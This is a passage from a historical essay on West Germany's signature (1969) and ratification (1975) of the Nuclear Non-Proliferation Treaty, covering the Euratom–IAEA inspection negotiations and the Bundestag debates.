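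Few other European states had yet to sign the treaty. That day, according to Hansard (1969), the British foreign secretary told the House of Commons that the only European states that had not signed were Albania, France, Portugal, Spain, Switzerland and West Germany. A Labour member then asked whether the change of government in Bonn might alter West Germany's attitude.

Brandt then dropped Kiesinger's condition. The State Department's *Telegram 14146 From the Embassy in Germany to the Department of State* contains the talking points that his officials sent ahead to Washington. They said that the spring exchange with Moscow had not been entirely satisfactory, and that Bonn would end it and use the talks on renouncing force to discuss the supposed right of intervention. Moscow responded by moderating its propaganda against West Germany, and it accepted the American plan for the two superpowers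 to deposit their ratifications together.

### The talks in Washington and the debate in Bonn

Most of the fourteen talking points returned to questions that the previous cabinet had left open. Bonn asked for the promised statement on the Soviet claim and for public confirmation that NATO would continue. It wanted permission to tell Bundestag committees, in closed session, how the allies had secretly defined "control" of nuclear weapons. It also asked for American support for a permanent seat on the IAEA's board. One question was how to respond if Moscow challenged the American interpretations of the treaty after the United States had ratified it.

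The two delegations met from 29 to 31 October. Roth, who had replaced Schnippenkötter as disarmament commissioner, took part. The Americans answered the question about a Soviet challenge by pointing to the joint deposit. They said they would not cut their forces in Europe unilaterally, and they agreed to the statements on NATO and the Soviet claim. According to Goroku, both sides were satisfied that nothing remained unsettled. The Germans had said beforehand that they needed no new guarantees, and most of the guarantees they received repeated earlier ones.

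Bonn wanted the American statement by 7 November, in time for the Bundestag debate. In *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rogers to President Nixon*, Rogers explained that the Germans feared the treaty might outlast NATO and leave them with neither American protection nor the means to replace it. He assured Nixon that the statement "in no way adds to our existing international commitments". Kissinger did not approve it for the president until 12 November, the day Brandt and Scheel defended the treaty in parliament.

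The CDU and CSU had submitted formal questions about the treaty and used the debate to attack it, so Brandt could not sign as early as he had planned. In the CSU's weekly on 15 November, Strauss argued against signing, citing Schnippenkötter's old memorandum on the ambiguity of Articles I and II. The Bundestag's foreign and defence committees discussed the treaty in a confidential joint meeting on 27 November, and West Germany signed the next day.

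Brandt had a second reason to hurry. The European Community's heads of government were to meet in The Hague in December, and West Germany could not ratify the treaty until Euratom and the IAEA had agreed on inspections. Euratom first needed a common negotiating position, and Brandt wanted to have signed before he pressed the other leaders for one.

### The note, the statement and the American reply

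West Germany signed the treaty in Washington, London and Moscow on 28 November. In Washington, Ambassador Rolf Pauls wrote a reference to a West German note above his signature, then handed Rogers the note and a statement of nineteen points. *Vorbehalte der Bundesregierung bei Unterzeichnung des NPT 1975* (IALANA, 2020) reprints both. The Americans knew the contents in advance because their embassy had telegraphed the text two days earlier (Wilson Center, *US Embassy Bonn Telegram 15293*, 1969). Rogers read a prepared reply (State Department, *FRG and Swiss NPT Signatures*, 1969).

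| Subject | What Bonn declared | What Washington answered |
|---|---|---|
| NATO | NATO "or an equivalent security system" continues to protect West Germany | An armed attack would bring an immediate allied response; Nixon's pledge to NATO stands |
| Use of force | The Charter's ban on force applies to West Germany without restriction | Articles 53 and 107 give no right of intervention; the three Western powers follow Article 2 towards Bonn |
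| Emergencies | Bonn may protect its supreme interests under the right of self-defence | Nothing in the public reply |
| European unification | The treaty will not hamper it | Earlier American interpretations of the treaty remain valid |
| Disarmament | Talks should begin without delay | Talks on strategic arms have begun in Helsinki |
| East Germany | Signing does not imply recognition | Rogers spoke of a nation that "remains divided" |
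| Research and industry | The treaty must never restrict peaceful nuclear work | A common reading, confirmed in the October talks |
| Ratification | Only after Euratom and the IAEA reach an agreement | A promise in October to help those talks along |

The NATO clause dealt with the problem Rogers had described to Nixon. Under the 1949 North Atlantic Treaty, any ally could leave NATO on a year's notice from 1969 onwards, while the NPT would run for at least twenty-five years. In October Bonn had wanted to say that it would remain free, "together with other European states", to take security measures if NATO dissolved or shrank substantially. To Moscow, this would have sounded like a plan for a European bomb. The final statement mentions neither the other European states nor NATO's decline, and refers only to self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, a right every state already has.

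Bonn's wording on the use of force closely followed the failed exchange of the spring. The note says that the treaty applies to West Germany as it does to other parties, and that Resolution 255 covers the country "without any restriction". Moscow had already conceded both points in February. The statement then calls the ban on force in Article 2 an "indispensable prerequisite" of the treaty and says that it protects West Germany too, a point Moscow had refused to concede. Bonn put this on record unilaterally, in a document it delivered in Moscow on the same day, and went ahead without waiting for a reply. Moscow stayed silent. The American answer was firmer, but it bound only the allies, who had never claimed a right to invade.

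The clause on unification was short because the American interpretation already covered the European option. Rogers reaffirmed that interpretation only in general terms, as part of what the previous administration had told the Senate.

Bonn wrote most about research and industry. The note put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to stop a civilian project, so nobody could prohibit one, or refuse to supply it, merely by alleging that it could help to make weapons. West Germany would also decide for itself which exports needed inspection, and would accept no definition that it had not approved. Bonn also dropped a claim from its October talking points that non-nuclear states could carry out peaceful nuclear explosions themselves if somebody found a way to tell such devices from weapons. In the note, it accepted that at present the devices could serve as weapons. None of this bound other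 governments, but West German diplomats could cite the note in later disputes.

The ratification clause mattered most in practice. It followed an agreement of 31 July 1968, in which the five Euratom members without nuclear weapons decided to delay ratification until the IAEA accepted a satisfactory arrangement, and to state this condition if they signed. Washington had also secretly assured them in November 1967 that it would look at the state of those talks before ratifying, according to *Aufzeichnung des Ministerialdirektors Ruete* (1969). But the United States deposited its ratification three years before there was an agreement, so Bonn's own condition was the stronger protection. It allowed Brandt to make the political gesture to Moscow at once, while delaying the legal duties and inspections until West German industry had terms it could accept.

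### Would Kiesinger have signed?

If the FDP had chosen the CDU, Kiesinger might have stayed in office, and there are good reasons to think he would eventually have signed. He said as much in 1969, and he had postponed the treaty but never rejected it. The election had removed the danger of losing votes to the NPD. More of his own supporters favoured the treaty than opposed it, and according to the Wilson Center's account, a slowly growing number of sceptics in Bonn had come to accept accession. Schröder, his defence minister, told the Americans in February that a national German bomb was not an issue at all.

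But Kiesinger would still have needed Strauss, and more than before in a coalition with the small FDP. He had also told Nixon that he could not justify a signature while Moscow kept its claim, and Moscow had twice refused to drop it. The attacks by CDU and CSU deputies in November are weaker evidence that he would not have signed, because an opposition can reject a treaty without having to face the allies.

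The 1969 election decided the date of West Germany's signature. A re-elected Kiesinger would probably have signed too, but much later than November 1969, and perhaps only after Moscow had offered wording on the use of force that he could show to his party. Both superpowers were waiting for West Germany to sign before they ratified, so a delay would have kept the treaty from coming into force in March 1970. Many governments besides Washington would then have increased their pressure on Bonn.

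### The Moscow Treaty

Brandt's government began talks with Moscow on renouncing force soon after it signed the NPT. On 12 August 1970 he and Kosygin signed the Moscow Treaty, in which both countries agreed to settle their disputes peacefully and not to threaten or use force "pursuant to Article 2" of the UN Charter. The Soviet Union had refused to make that commitment seventeen months earlier, when Kiesinger offered to sign the NPT in exchange.

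In the Moscow Treaty, the Soviet Union accepted in writing that the ban on force governed its relations with West Germany, although the treaty did not mention Articles 53 and 107, which remained in the UN Charter. In return, Bonn conceded more than its signature on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Moscow Treaty also declared Europe's existing frontiers inviolable, including Poland's western border and the line between the two German states. Many in the CDU and CSU had feared since 1967 that giving up nuclear weapons would lead to this.

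## How did Bonn get inspections it could accept?

Bonn had made its ratification depend on talks between Euratom and the IAEA. The talks had to settle who would inspect West German nuclear plants and how much the inspectors could see. Governments had been arguing about both points since 1966, and IAEA inspectors did not arrive in West Germany until 1977.

### Two inspectorates

Euratom already legally owned all the fissile material its members used for peaceful purposes. Even national officials needed Euratom's consent to enter four plants in their own countries, as Foster told the Soviets in August 1967. His remarks appear in a formerly secret history of the negotiations released by the U.S. Department of State.

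Soviet diplomats called inspection by Euratom "self-inspection", because every Euratom member belonged to NATO. They asked who would trust an "Arab-atom" if some Arab states founded one to inspect themselves. Rusk said he had faith in Euratom's inspectors but did not know how to persuade 120 other countries to trust them. The Soviet objection had some force, because Euratom's inspectors had to prevent military use only where a supplier such as the United States had demanded it, and in 1960 France had withdrawn its plutonium plants at Marcoule from their control.

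In September 1966 Poland, Czechoslovakia and East Germany offered to accept IAEA inspection if West Germany did the same. East Germany also wanted admission to the agency in return. Washington had to prod Bonn even to say that it would study the offers.

West German industry's best-known fear was espionage. Reactor builders, and firms hoping to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, did not want inspectors from communist countries in their plants. They were also unfamiliar with the IAEA. Kuentzel notes that only three of its 150 senior officials in 1967 were West German, while Bonn paid about a third of Euratom's costs. Firms also expected two sets of inspectors to interrupt production, and thought research and investment might move to France, where the IAEA would not inspect.

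Washington could partly answer West German fears of espionage, since IAEA rules let a host country reject individual inspectors. A government could also refuse inspectors from any country that did not accept inspections itself, which included the Soviet Union.

Kuentzel suspects a military motive as well. Walter Hallstein, the West German president of the European Economic Community's Commission, said in March 1967 that the threat to the European option was the main question about the treaty. IAEA inspection would have made a joint European weapons programme harder to start. But Hallstein was speaking for the Commission, and France showed no wish to share weapons with Germany, so commercial worries explain more of Bonn's persistence.

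### From a blank space to Article III

In the winter of 1966–67 the Soviets would have accepted a treaty with no inspection article. Foster and Seaborg wanted one because it could spread IAEA inspection around the world, and the Senate might have rejected a treaty without one. The Soviets insisted only that any inspections be the same for all non-nuclear members, apart from a transition period for Euratom.

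| Draft | Who would inspect the Euratom countries | Response |
|---|---|---|
| January 1967 | The IAEA, "as soon as practicable", after a transition | Bonn and the Euratom Commission refused; Moscow found the phrase too weak |
| End of March 1967 | Euratom, with the IAEA verifying its work, but the IAEA alone if they reached no agreement in three years | The Euratom countries refused the deadline, which critics called a "guillotine" |
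| 25 April 1967 | Euratom, with IAEA verification, and no penalty for missing the deadline | The Soviet negotiator, Alexei Roshchin, rejected it at once |
| 24 August 1967 | The superpowers left Article III blank | |
| 1 September 1967 | The IAEA, under agreements that states could make "either individually or together with other States" | The Benelux countries wanted small changes; Bonn and Rome objected |
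| 2 November 1967 | The same, but with the inspections "set forth in an agreement" still to be negotiated | Roshchin accepted it in January 1968 |

The words "together with other States" let Euratom negotiate for its members without being named in the treaty. Roshchin offered this wording on 1 September as his own compromise. Kuentzel, relying on Seaborg's later account, says that the American and Soviet delegations in Geneva had written it together, then presented it in Washington as a Soviet proposal and in Moscow as an American one. They did so, he says, because Rusk had promised Brandt not to change the American draft without consulting him. The secret American history does not mention this, but it records that members of the two delegations worked on the wording in late August.

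Bonn had three main complaints about the September draft of the inspection article. The draft covered whole facilities as well as the material in them, did not limit the IAEA to verifying Euratom's inspections, and did not recognise that Euratom, as a supranational body, was more than a group of states acting together. When the cabinet's defence council met on 12 October, Stoltenberg and Karl Carstens, the top official in the defence ministry, reportedly advised Kiesinger to sink the treaty over this article. Brandt persuaded him to take a more moderate line. Brandt then wrote to Rusk that West Germany would accept inspection if the United States and Britain volunteered for it and France stayed under Euratom's control, but that it would not accept "double controls".

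The Dutch broke the deadlock on 24 October, when their foreign minister, Joseph Luns, announced that the Netherlands would sign alone if the Euratom countries did not agree soon. Three days later, experts from the five non-nuclear members settled on common principles. Inspectors would check material rather than facilities, the IAEA would verify Euratom's inspections under an agreement between the two bodies, and no deadline should weaken Euratom's position in negotiating that agreement.

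The dispute then narrowed to the word order of one sentence. Moscow wanted states to accept inspection "in accordance with" the IAEA's statute and system, as set out in an agreement. The American text mentioned the agreement first, which made it easier to claim that the negotiators could shape the inspections as they liked. In December some State Department officials were ready to settle for recommending inspection rather than requiring it, but the American arms control agency resisted. Roshchin gave way on 15 January 1968 after Fisher, the arms control agency's deputy director, agreed to say publicly that the IAEA must be able to satisfy itself that nobody was diverting material.

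Fisher also said that the IAEA should use existing records and inspections to avoid duplication. The superpowers submitted the text three days later. Bonn had preserved Euratom's inspectorate but had not obtained a promise that the IAEA would only check paperwork. In October, the Americans had privately told their allies that the IAEA's role should fall somewhere between checking paperwork and carrying out a complete second inspection.

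### The American and British offers

Bonn wanted the nuclear powers to open their civil plants to inspection too, because it expected Washington and London to take more care to keep inspections light if their own plants were inspected. Inspecting a country that already has the bomb does nothing to stop it getting one, and Kuentzel thinks the demand wasted the IAEA's limited resources.

On 2 December 1967 President Johnson announced that the United States would accept IAEA inspection of all its nuclear activities except those "with direct national security significance". Britain made a similar offer two days later. The offers would take effect when inspections under the treaty began. They removed Canada's objection that the treaty's inspection article discriminated against countries without nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union made no such offer.

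The 1967 US offer to accept IAEA inspections of its civil nuclear plants mattered more as a gesture than in practice. By 1985 the IAEA was inspecting four of roughly 250 such plants.

### What the Karlsruhe researchers proposed

Bonn's technical answer came from the nuclear research centre at Karlsruhe, where the physicist Wolf Häfele led work on fast breeder reactors. Häfele argued that inspectors should use instruments to follow the flow of fissile material at a few "strategic points" and leave the rest of the plant alone. Breeders would use plutonium by the tonne, so frequent inspections of the old kind threatened to be expensive. Foreign Office papers from 1967 describe the idea of "black boxes" on the chimney. The inspector would ideally be like a gas man who reads the meter without entering the flat. Washington put the principle into the treaty's preamble in the summer of 1967, which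 pleased Bonn.

The method relies on bookkeeping. Inspectors start with the stock at the beginning of a period, add what came in, subtract what went out and compare the result with the stock they find at the end. The following example covers one year at a small reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from spent fuel, and uses figures invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Plutonium | Amount | Likely measurement error |
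|---|---|---|
| Stock at the start | 20 kg | ± 0.2 kg |
| Arrived in spent fuel | + 100 kg | ± 1.0 kg |
| Shipped as product | − 95 kg | ± 0.2 kg |
| Discarded in waste | − 1 kg | ± 0.1 kg |
| Stock that should remain | 24 kg | |
| Stock found at the end | 22 kg | ± 0.2 kg |
| Missing | 2 kg | ± 1.1 kg |

The errors partly cancel out, so they combine to about 1.1 kg, the square root of the sum of their squares. A shortfall of 2 kg is nearly twice that. If the errors follow a bell curve, a plant where nothing had been stolen would show a gap at least this large about three times in a hundred. The inspectors would have reason to ask questions, but they could not accuse anyone of theft.

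Inspectors need to measure only the fuel arriving, the product and waste leaving, and the stock to draw up this account. They do not need to see the chemical process in between, which the firm wants to protect. At an enrichment plant they could weigh the uranium going in and coming out without looking at the centrifuges.

The method gets weaker as plants get bigger. A plant handling ten times as much fuel, with the same 1 per cent error, could lose track of 10 kg of plutonium a year. American analysts had reckoned in 1966 that a weapon needed less than that. Inspectors can reduce the error by drawing up accounts more often. Each quarterly account would cover 250 kg of incoming plutonium and have an error of about 2.5 kg, although someone who took 2 kg every quarter might still escape notice.

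Each account also requires the operator to stop and flush the plant so that inspectors can measure what is inside. In 1970 the IAEA estimated that a country could turn plutonium from a reprocessing plant into a bomb in ten days. Catching a theft in time would therefore have meant emptying the plant about 36 times a year. The agency's staff proposed emptying it every quarter, as a compromise with the operators' interests.

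Häfele's instruments also proved harder to build than he had hoped. Kuentzel found in 1992 that the Karlsruhe researchers had still not developed a reliable substitute for human inspectors in plants that handled plutonium and uranium. By then the idea had already helped Bonn politically by giving it a scientific argument for limiting where inspectors could go.

### The model agreement of 1971

In April 1970 the IAEA's board of governors set up a committee to write a standard inspection agreement for all the treaty's non-nuclear members. More than forty governments sent delegates, and Kurt Waldheim, then Austria's ambassador to the United Nations, chaired it. The committee finished the text in February 1971 after 82 sessions, and the board adopted it in April as Information Circular 153 (INFCIRC/153).

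Under the older rules, once a government had placed a plant under inspection, inspectors could enter it at any time if it held or could produce more than 60 kg of fissile material. The IAEA's staff, the United States and, at first, the Soviet Union wanted to keep as much of this system as possible. West Germany and Japan wanted a lighter one, and Britain mediated. Bonn's delegate, Werner Ungerer, had instructions from the cabinet's defence council. His position was strong because everyone knew that West Germany might not ratify the treaty if it disliked the result. Japan had tied its own ratification to West Germany's.

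Ungerer did much of his bargaining with Myron Kratzer of the US Atomic Energy Commission, who had no clear instructions from Washington. They talked informally, in restaurants and corridors. Ungerer also dealt directly with the Soviet delegation, which had attacked the strategic points but then became much more restrained. Kuentzel attributes this change to Ostpolitik and Moscow's wish for West German ratification.

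The model agreement met most of Bonn's demands:

- Inspections concern nuclear material, and their number has an upper limit for each plant.
- Routine inspectors go only to the strategic points, and operators can keep them out of areas that contain commercial secrets.
- Each state runs its own accounting system, which the IAEA verifies with independent measurements.
- The agency must keep the number, intensity and length of its inspections to a minimum.

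The delegates left their disagreement over strategic points unresolved in the text. Article 76 limits inspectors to these points, but Article 116 defines them broadly enough to include any place inspectors need to see to do their work, so firms and inspectors would have to argue later about particular rooms.

The New York Times reported in July 1970 that American disarmament experts feared inspectors would become little more than auditors. Kuentzel agrees, and believes that governments put the treaty's acceptability ahead of its credibility. He partly blames the resulting rules for the failure to stop Iraq, a treaty member, from working on nuclear weapons. His criticism is fair with regard to access within a plant. But the older system gave inspectors wide access only to plants that a government had chosen to submit, whereas the treaty put all of a member's peaceful nuclear material under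 inspection. A government willing to hide an entire plant could have cheated under either system.

### France's price for a joint mandate

Euratom could not negotiate with the IAEA until its members agreed on instructions, and one member, France, had refused to sign the treaty. In September 1967 the French foreign minister, Maurice Couve de Murville, had told the American ambassador that Euratom could not act without France and that France would not take part. American diplomats in Bonn and Brussels advised against pressing him, in case that hardened his position.

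After Bonn signed the treaty, Paris said it would let Euratom begin talks with the IAEA only if Euratom exempted France from its inspections. French officials reasoned that an agreement with the IAEA would give the agency influence over Euratom's inspectors. Because those inspectors also visited French civil plants, France would come under the influence of an agency to which it had no obligations.

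Bonn at first refused to exempt France from Euratom's control. It had insisted in 1967 that France stay under that control, and it feared that an exemption would damage European integration. But a lasting quarrel with Paris threatened integration even more, and Bonn could not ratify the treaty without the talks. Bonn gave in, and France agreed to a joint mandate for the talks.

France wanted West Germany bound by the treaty, so it had some reason not to block the talks forever. But delay hurt Bonn more than Paris, because it threatened Brandt's Ostpolitik and both superpowers were pressing him to ratify.

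The members also had to agree on what "verification" meant. Bonn had wanted the IAEA to inspect Euratom's inspectors, with no right to inspect plants itself. The Dutch again threatened to act alone, and the Dutch and Belgian view prevailed. Euratom would inspect the plants, and the IAEA would check its methods and reports and occasionally send inspectors to observe.

### Dividing the work

The talks opened in Brussels on 9 November 1971. Helmut Sigrist, Euratom's West German chief negotiator, said Euratom would not hand over the inspections. His IAEA counterpart, David Fischer, answered that the treaty gave the job to the IAEA, which was willing to cooperate with Euratom. Fischer's team slowly moved the discussion from principle to practical arrangements, while Sigrist had to clear each step with the member states. Both sides needed an agreement, because without one the Euratom countries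 risked losing American nuclear supplies and the IAEA could not claim to run a worldwide system.

The negotiators finished on 21 July 1972. They had argued even over the title. Sigrist wanted to call the document a verification agreement, and Fischer wanted to call it a safeguards agreement. They settled on a neutral title that referred to carrying out Article III, but officials in Bonn kept calling it the *Verifikationsabkommen*.

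Euratom, the IAEA and Euratom's seven non-nuclear members, which now included Denmark and Ireland, signed the agreement on 5 April 1973, and the IAEA published it as INFCIRC/193. It kept most of the 1971 model and added a protocol dividing the work between Euratom and the IAEA. Depending on the type of plant, Euratom would carry out 20 to 50 per cent of the maximum number of inspections the model allowed, and the IAEA 6 to 15 per cent. IAEA inspectors could also observe about 20 to 35 per cent of Euratom's inspections, but they could act independently only in defined exceptional cases.

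Nearly four more years passed before the agreement took effect. Euratom's inspectors had wider powers than IAEA inspectors had under the treaty, so the Commission had to rewrite its own rules and operators had to change their procedures. The new regulation came into force in January 1977 and the agreement on 21 February. IAEA inspectors made their first visits to West Germany in March.

### How equal was the result?

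Bonn obtained only limited equality with Britain and the United States, because they volunteered to accept partial inspections, while West Germany had to accept full ones.

Bonn ended up less equal to France than before. The 1957 Euratom treaty had placed both countries' civil plants under the same inspectors, and Bonn gave up that principle of equal treatment to get the talks started. The agreement did protect trade between the two countries, since the IAEA would not inspect shipments of nuclear material within the Community, including those to and from France.

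Japan prevented Bonn from gaining a lasting privilege by refusing to accept stricter treatment than Euratom's members received. It built a national inspection system on the Euratom pattern, but Washington rejected its demand for formal recognition of this system. The model agreement still gave every member state's own accounting system the first role in tracking nuclear material. Bonn and Tokyo thus obtained lighter inspections for all member states.

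Bonn also ended up with stricter inspections of the plants its industry most wanted to protect. After India's nuclear test in 1974, both superpowers came to think the 1972 arrangements were too weak for plants that enriched uranium or separated plutonium. Fischer returned to Brussels, where Sigrist's British successor, Leonard Williams, was more accommodating. By 1979 they had agreed that joint teams, with Euratom in the majority, would inspect these plants and that both headquarters could analyse the samples independently. In return, Euratom's inspectors were now also limited to strategic points there.

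A West German law passed in November 1979 let operators turn away an IAEA inspector to protect confidential information. Kuentzel reads it as a further attempt to weaken inspection, though the model agreement already allowed such protection. The IAEA and Euratom inspectorates kept quarrelling, and in 1985 the IAEA complained publicly about the difficulties. Fischer thought it would have been cheaper for Euratom to leave most of the work to the IAEA. He suspected that France preferred to keep Euratom's inspectors in German plants because it did not trust the IAEA to watch the plants closely enough.

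## Why did ratification take until 1975?

The inspection agreement of April 1973 met the condition that Bonn had set when it signed the treaty, but West Germany took two more years to become a party. The Bundestag voted in February 1974, and the treaty became binding only when Bonn deposited its instrument of ratification on 2 May 1975. Accounts often blur these steps, and the heading of IALANA's page of German declarations dates the signing to 1975.

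| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 5 April 1973 | Euratom, its non-nuclear members and the IAEA sign the inspection agreement |
| May 1973 | The government sends the bills on the NPT and the inspection agreement to the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments |
| September 1973 | The bills reach the Bundestag |
| 8 November 1973 | First reading |
| 20 February 1974 | Final debate and vote in the Bundestag |
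| 7 March 1974 | Bavaria moves to stop the NPT bill in the Bundesrat |
| 4 June 1974 | The government promulgates the ratification law |
| 2 May 1975 | West Germany and its Euratom partners deposit their ratifications |
| 7 May 1976 | The official gazette announces the entry into force |

The governing SPD and FDP had won a comfortable majority in the November 1972 election and could have moved faster, but they wanted the support of as much of the opposition as possible. According to Kuentzel, the government answered about a hundred confidential questions from deputies, and the Foreign Affairs Committee held two full-day special sessions on the European option.

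West Germany could delay ratification without losing its nuclear fuel supply only because the United States was patient. The NPT allows its members to supply nuclear fuel to non-nuclear states only under inspection, and the inspections had not begun. The Deutscher Bundestag's *81. Sitzung* (1974), the record of the final debate, describes an unwritten "rule of reason" under which the United States kept delivering enriched uranium, over Soviet objections, because it expected West Germany and its partners to ratify the inspection agreement within a reasonable time.

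### How the CDU and CSU divided

In the debate of November 1969, for which the Deutscher Bundestag's *10. Sitzung* (1969) lists Stoltenberg as the first speaker, the CDU and CSU had opposed signature almost unanimously. Four years later they disagreed about what to do next:

- Most of the CDU would accept ratification if the government strengthened the European option.
- A CDU minority wanted to approve the inspection agreement and leave the NPT undecided.
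- The CSU wanted to use the two parties' majority in the Bundesrat to bring down both.

Alfred Seidl, who led the CSU in the Bavarian state parliament, made the bluntest case against the treaty. In August 1973 he wrote in the party's weekly that if Western Europe did not create a nuclear force with German participation within a reasonable time, any government in Bonn would have to consider nuclear weapons for its own army. He argued that the treaty should not rule this out. The Social Democrats attacked him for it, and Kuentzel found no CSU politician who publicly disagreed with him. Still, the CSU did not repeat its 1967 campaign, and its weekly printed only two articles on the treaty that winter.

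Strauss warned the joint CDU/CSU parliamentary group against ratification in a letter. The group then met for four hours, and the treaty's opponents won 63 to 57, partly because of Strauss's skill as a speaker. The meeting almost certainly took place on 12 February 1974. Kuentzel dates it to 12 December 1973, but he relies on a newspaper of 14 February 1974, and the Wilson Center cites minutes of a special meeting on 12 February.

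| Vote | For the NPT | Against |
|---|---|---|
| CDU/CSU members of the Defence Committee, 16 January 1974 | 0 | All |
| CDU/CSU members of the Foreign Affairs Committee | 7 | 8 |
| CDU/CSU parliamentary group, 12 February | 57 | 63 |
| CDU/CSU in the Bundestag, 20 February | At most 111 | 90 |
| SPD and FDP in the Bundestag, 20 February | At least 244 | 0 |
| Whole Bundestag, 20 February | 355 | 90 |

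By Kuentzel's count, 90 of the 201 CDU and CSU deputies with a vote rejected the treaty on 20 February. The CSU, which held 48 seats, opposed it as a bloc, so at least 42 of the noes came from the CDU. Only 120 members had voted at the CDU/CSU group's meeting eight days earlier, which explains how the treaty's opponents could win there but be a minority of the group on 20 February.

The Bundestag approved the inspection agreement unanimously the same day. The CSU had therefore given up the idea of defeating both texts, at least in that chamber.

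### The case against

Alois Mertes spoke for the opponents. He had been a diplomat in Schnippenkötter's part of the Foreign Office and one of the "fundamentalists" there. He also had to present the case for the treaty, because Birrenbach, who was to report for the CDU/CSU members of the committee, was ill. Mertes read Birrenbach's manuscript aloud before giving his own speech.

Mertes said his side stood by the 1954 renunciation and would support a fair, clear and universal treaty. He objected to the NPT partly because of its timing. Of the twelve countries he considered able to build nuclear weapons, only Australia, Canada and Sweden had ratified it, and Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel and South Africa had not even signed. He thought it unfair to cite the many other members, such as Afghanistan or the Vatican, because they could never have had nuclear weapons anyway. He wanted to ratify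 the inspection agreement at once to secure the fuel supply, but postpone the NPT until the results of détente were clearer.

Mertes also thought the bargain one-sided. In 1965 the UN General Assembly had asked for an acceptable balance of duties between nuclear and non-nuclear states, but the nuclear powers had promised only to negotiate about disarmament. He quoted Brandt, who had told the United Nations in September 1973 that the great dangers to mankind came from the great powers and not from the small ones.

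Mertes gave most weight to the ambiguity of Articles I and II. Schnippenkötter had written in 1968 that Moscow could read the ban on "indirect" control more widely than Washington did. Mertes could now support this with a Soviet memorandum of 21 November 1967, which had asked Bonn to renounce the production and acquisition of nuclear weapons, as well as direct or indirect "access" to them. Moscow offered to drop this clause if West Germany joined the NPT. Mertes concluded that the Soviets believed the treaty already forbade any kind of access.

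The memorandum is better evidence of what Moscow wanted in 1967 than of what it could claim in 1974. Birrenbach pointed out that Moscow had not objected to the American interpretations, either when its delegation in Geneva received them on 28 April 1967 or during ratification. He argued that if Moscow later returned to its old position, it would create a political problem but have no legal case.

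Manfred Wörner, who later became defence minister, made a narrower military argument. Even under the American interpretation, the treaty ruled out a European nuclear force unless Europe became a federation. He thought this made West Germany less safe, and he denied that rejecting the treaty would isolate the country or endanger NATO.

### What moved the supporters

Few of the CDU members who voted for the treaty had come to like it. Their main speaker was Carstens, now chairman of the parliamentary group, who as a senior official in 1967 had reportedly advised Kiesinger to sink the treaty over inspections. He called it a classic unequal treaty, said it had failed to become universal, and described February 1974 as "the worst moment one can imagine" for a final decision. He voted for it anyway, as did most of the older leaders. Kuentzel counts Kiesinger, Schröder and von Hassel among the supporters,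 along with the new party chairman, Helmut Kohl. Kiesinger's support makes it more plausible that he would eventually have signed if he had remained chancellor.

Kuentzel gives three reasons for the change: the needs of the nuclear industry, the fear of inviting easy criticism before the 1976 election, and the government's promise of a new declaration on Europe. The industry's needs became more important after the oil crisis of late 1973. Walther Leisler Kiep, a CDU politician, warned repeatedly that rejection would damage German firms and that Washington could not supply fuel without the inspection agreement.

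But the inspection agreement alone cannot explain why some of the party voted yes, since the opponents also approved of it. Both camps wanted the fuel, but they disagreed about whether Bonn could have the agreement without the treaty. Strauss said in Munich that the Americans would not cut off supplies if Bonn refused to ratify the NPT. Mertes cited Italy, which planned to ratify only the inspection agreement at first.

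Karl Moersch, speaking for the Foreign Office in the debate, replied that West Germany's partners had always assumed that everyone would ratify both. If they refused to go ahead without the NPT, Bonn would have to negotiate its own agreement with the IAEA. That would weaken Euratom and bring back the double inspections that the government had spent years trying to avoid. Italy did deposit its ratification of the NPT together with the others, which supported Moersch's argument.

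The eastern treaties removed some of the old objections. Bonn had normal relations with Moscow, both German states had joined the United Nations in 1973, and the quarrel over the enemy-state clauses had died down. But the treaties persuaded few sceptics. Carstens said it had become doubtful whether they had brought lasting peace much closer, and Mertes took the disputes over their wording as a warning against signing another ambiguous text with Moscow. The treaties mainly made refusing to ratify look pointless, because the CDU and CSU had already lost the larger argument about Ostpolitik and an election with it.

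Fear of isolation probably mattered most. Carstens reminded his colleagues that France was the only ally that rejected the treaty. Moersch told the Bundestag that the American minister in Bonn had called his government's interest in German ratification "undiminished" a few days earlier. The Foreign Affairs Committee's report, *Bericht und Antrag des Auswärtigen Ausschusses* (Deutscher Bundestag, 1974), refers to other countries' political expectations of West Germany.

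The Bundesrat is the best test of this explanation, because the CDU and CSU had a majority there and could have blocked the inspection agreement, and with it the NPT. In the Bundestag, the coalition had the votes to pass the treaty, so a CDU deputy could vote no without affecting the outcome. Mertes had to deny that his side was rejecting the treaty only because its adoption was certain. In the Bundesrat, Bavaria argued in a motion that several states had refused to ratify a treaty that divided nations into two classes, and that West Germany should join them. No other state made such a motion, and the Bundesrat let the treaty pass.

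### From the vote to the deposit

Brandt resigned and Helmut Schmidt became chancellor between the vote in February and the promulgation of the law in June. The new government kept the policy, and nothing suggests that the change of chancellor caused the delay.

India tested its nuclear device on 18 May 1974, seventeen days before Bonn promulgated the law. Kuentzel links the test to the later tightening of inspections but not to the date of the German deposit. The Bundestag had already voted, and the remaining steps did not depend on India. The test confirmed part of what Mertes had said in February, that India would stay outside the treaty because of China but accept enough inspection to keep receiving nuclear material.

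After June 1974 Bonn was waiting mainly for its partners. Denmark and Ireland had ratified the NPT before they joined the European Community, but Belgium, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands had not. If West Germany had deposited its ratification alone, it would have taken on the treaty's duties while the inspection agreement meant for all seven countries still could not take effect. Italy is the most likely cause of the delay, because it wanted to ratify only the inspection agreement at first.

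The five countries deposited their ratifications on 2 May 1975. The treaty's first review conference opened in Geneva three days later, so they could attend as full members. The timing suggests that the conference served as a deadline.

### The declaration of 1975

Bonn handed over a declaration of six points with its ratification, where it had needed nineteen in 1969. IALANA reprints both.

| Subject | In 1969 | In 1975 |
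|---|---|---|
| Disarmament | The treaty should be a milestone; talks should begin without delay | Repeated, with a call on the nuclear powers to "intensify their efforts" |
| NATO | NATO "or an equivalent security system" protects West Germany | NATO protects West Germany |
| European unification | The treaty will not hamper it | No provision may be interpreted so as to hamper it, "especially the creation of a European Union with appropriate competences" |
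| Civil nuclear research and industry | Long and detailed reservations | One sentence, and another against discrimination in international competition |
| American and British offers of inspection | Vital; other nuclear powers should follow | Repeated |
| Use of force, self-defence, East Germany | Separate points on each | Not mentioned |

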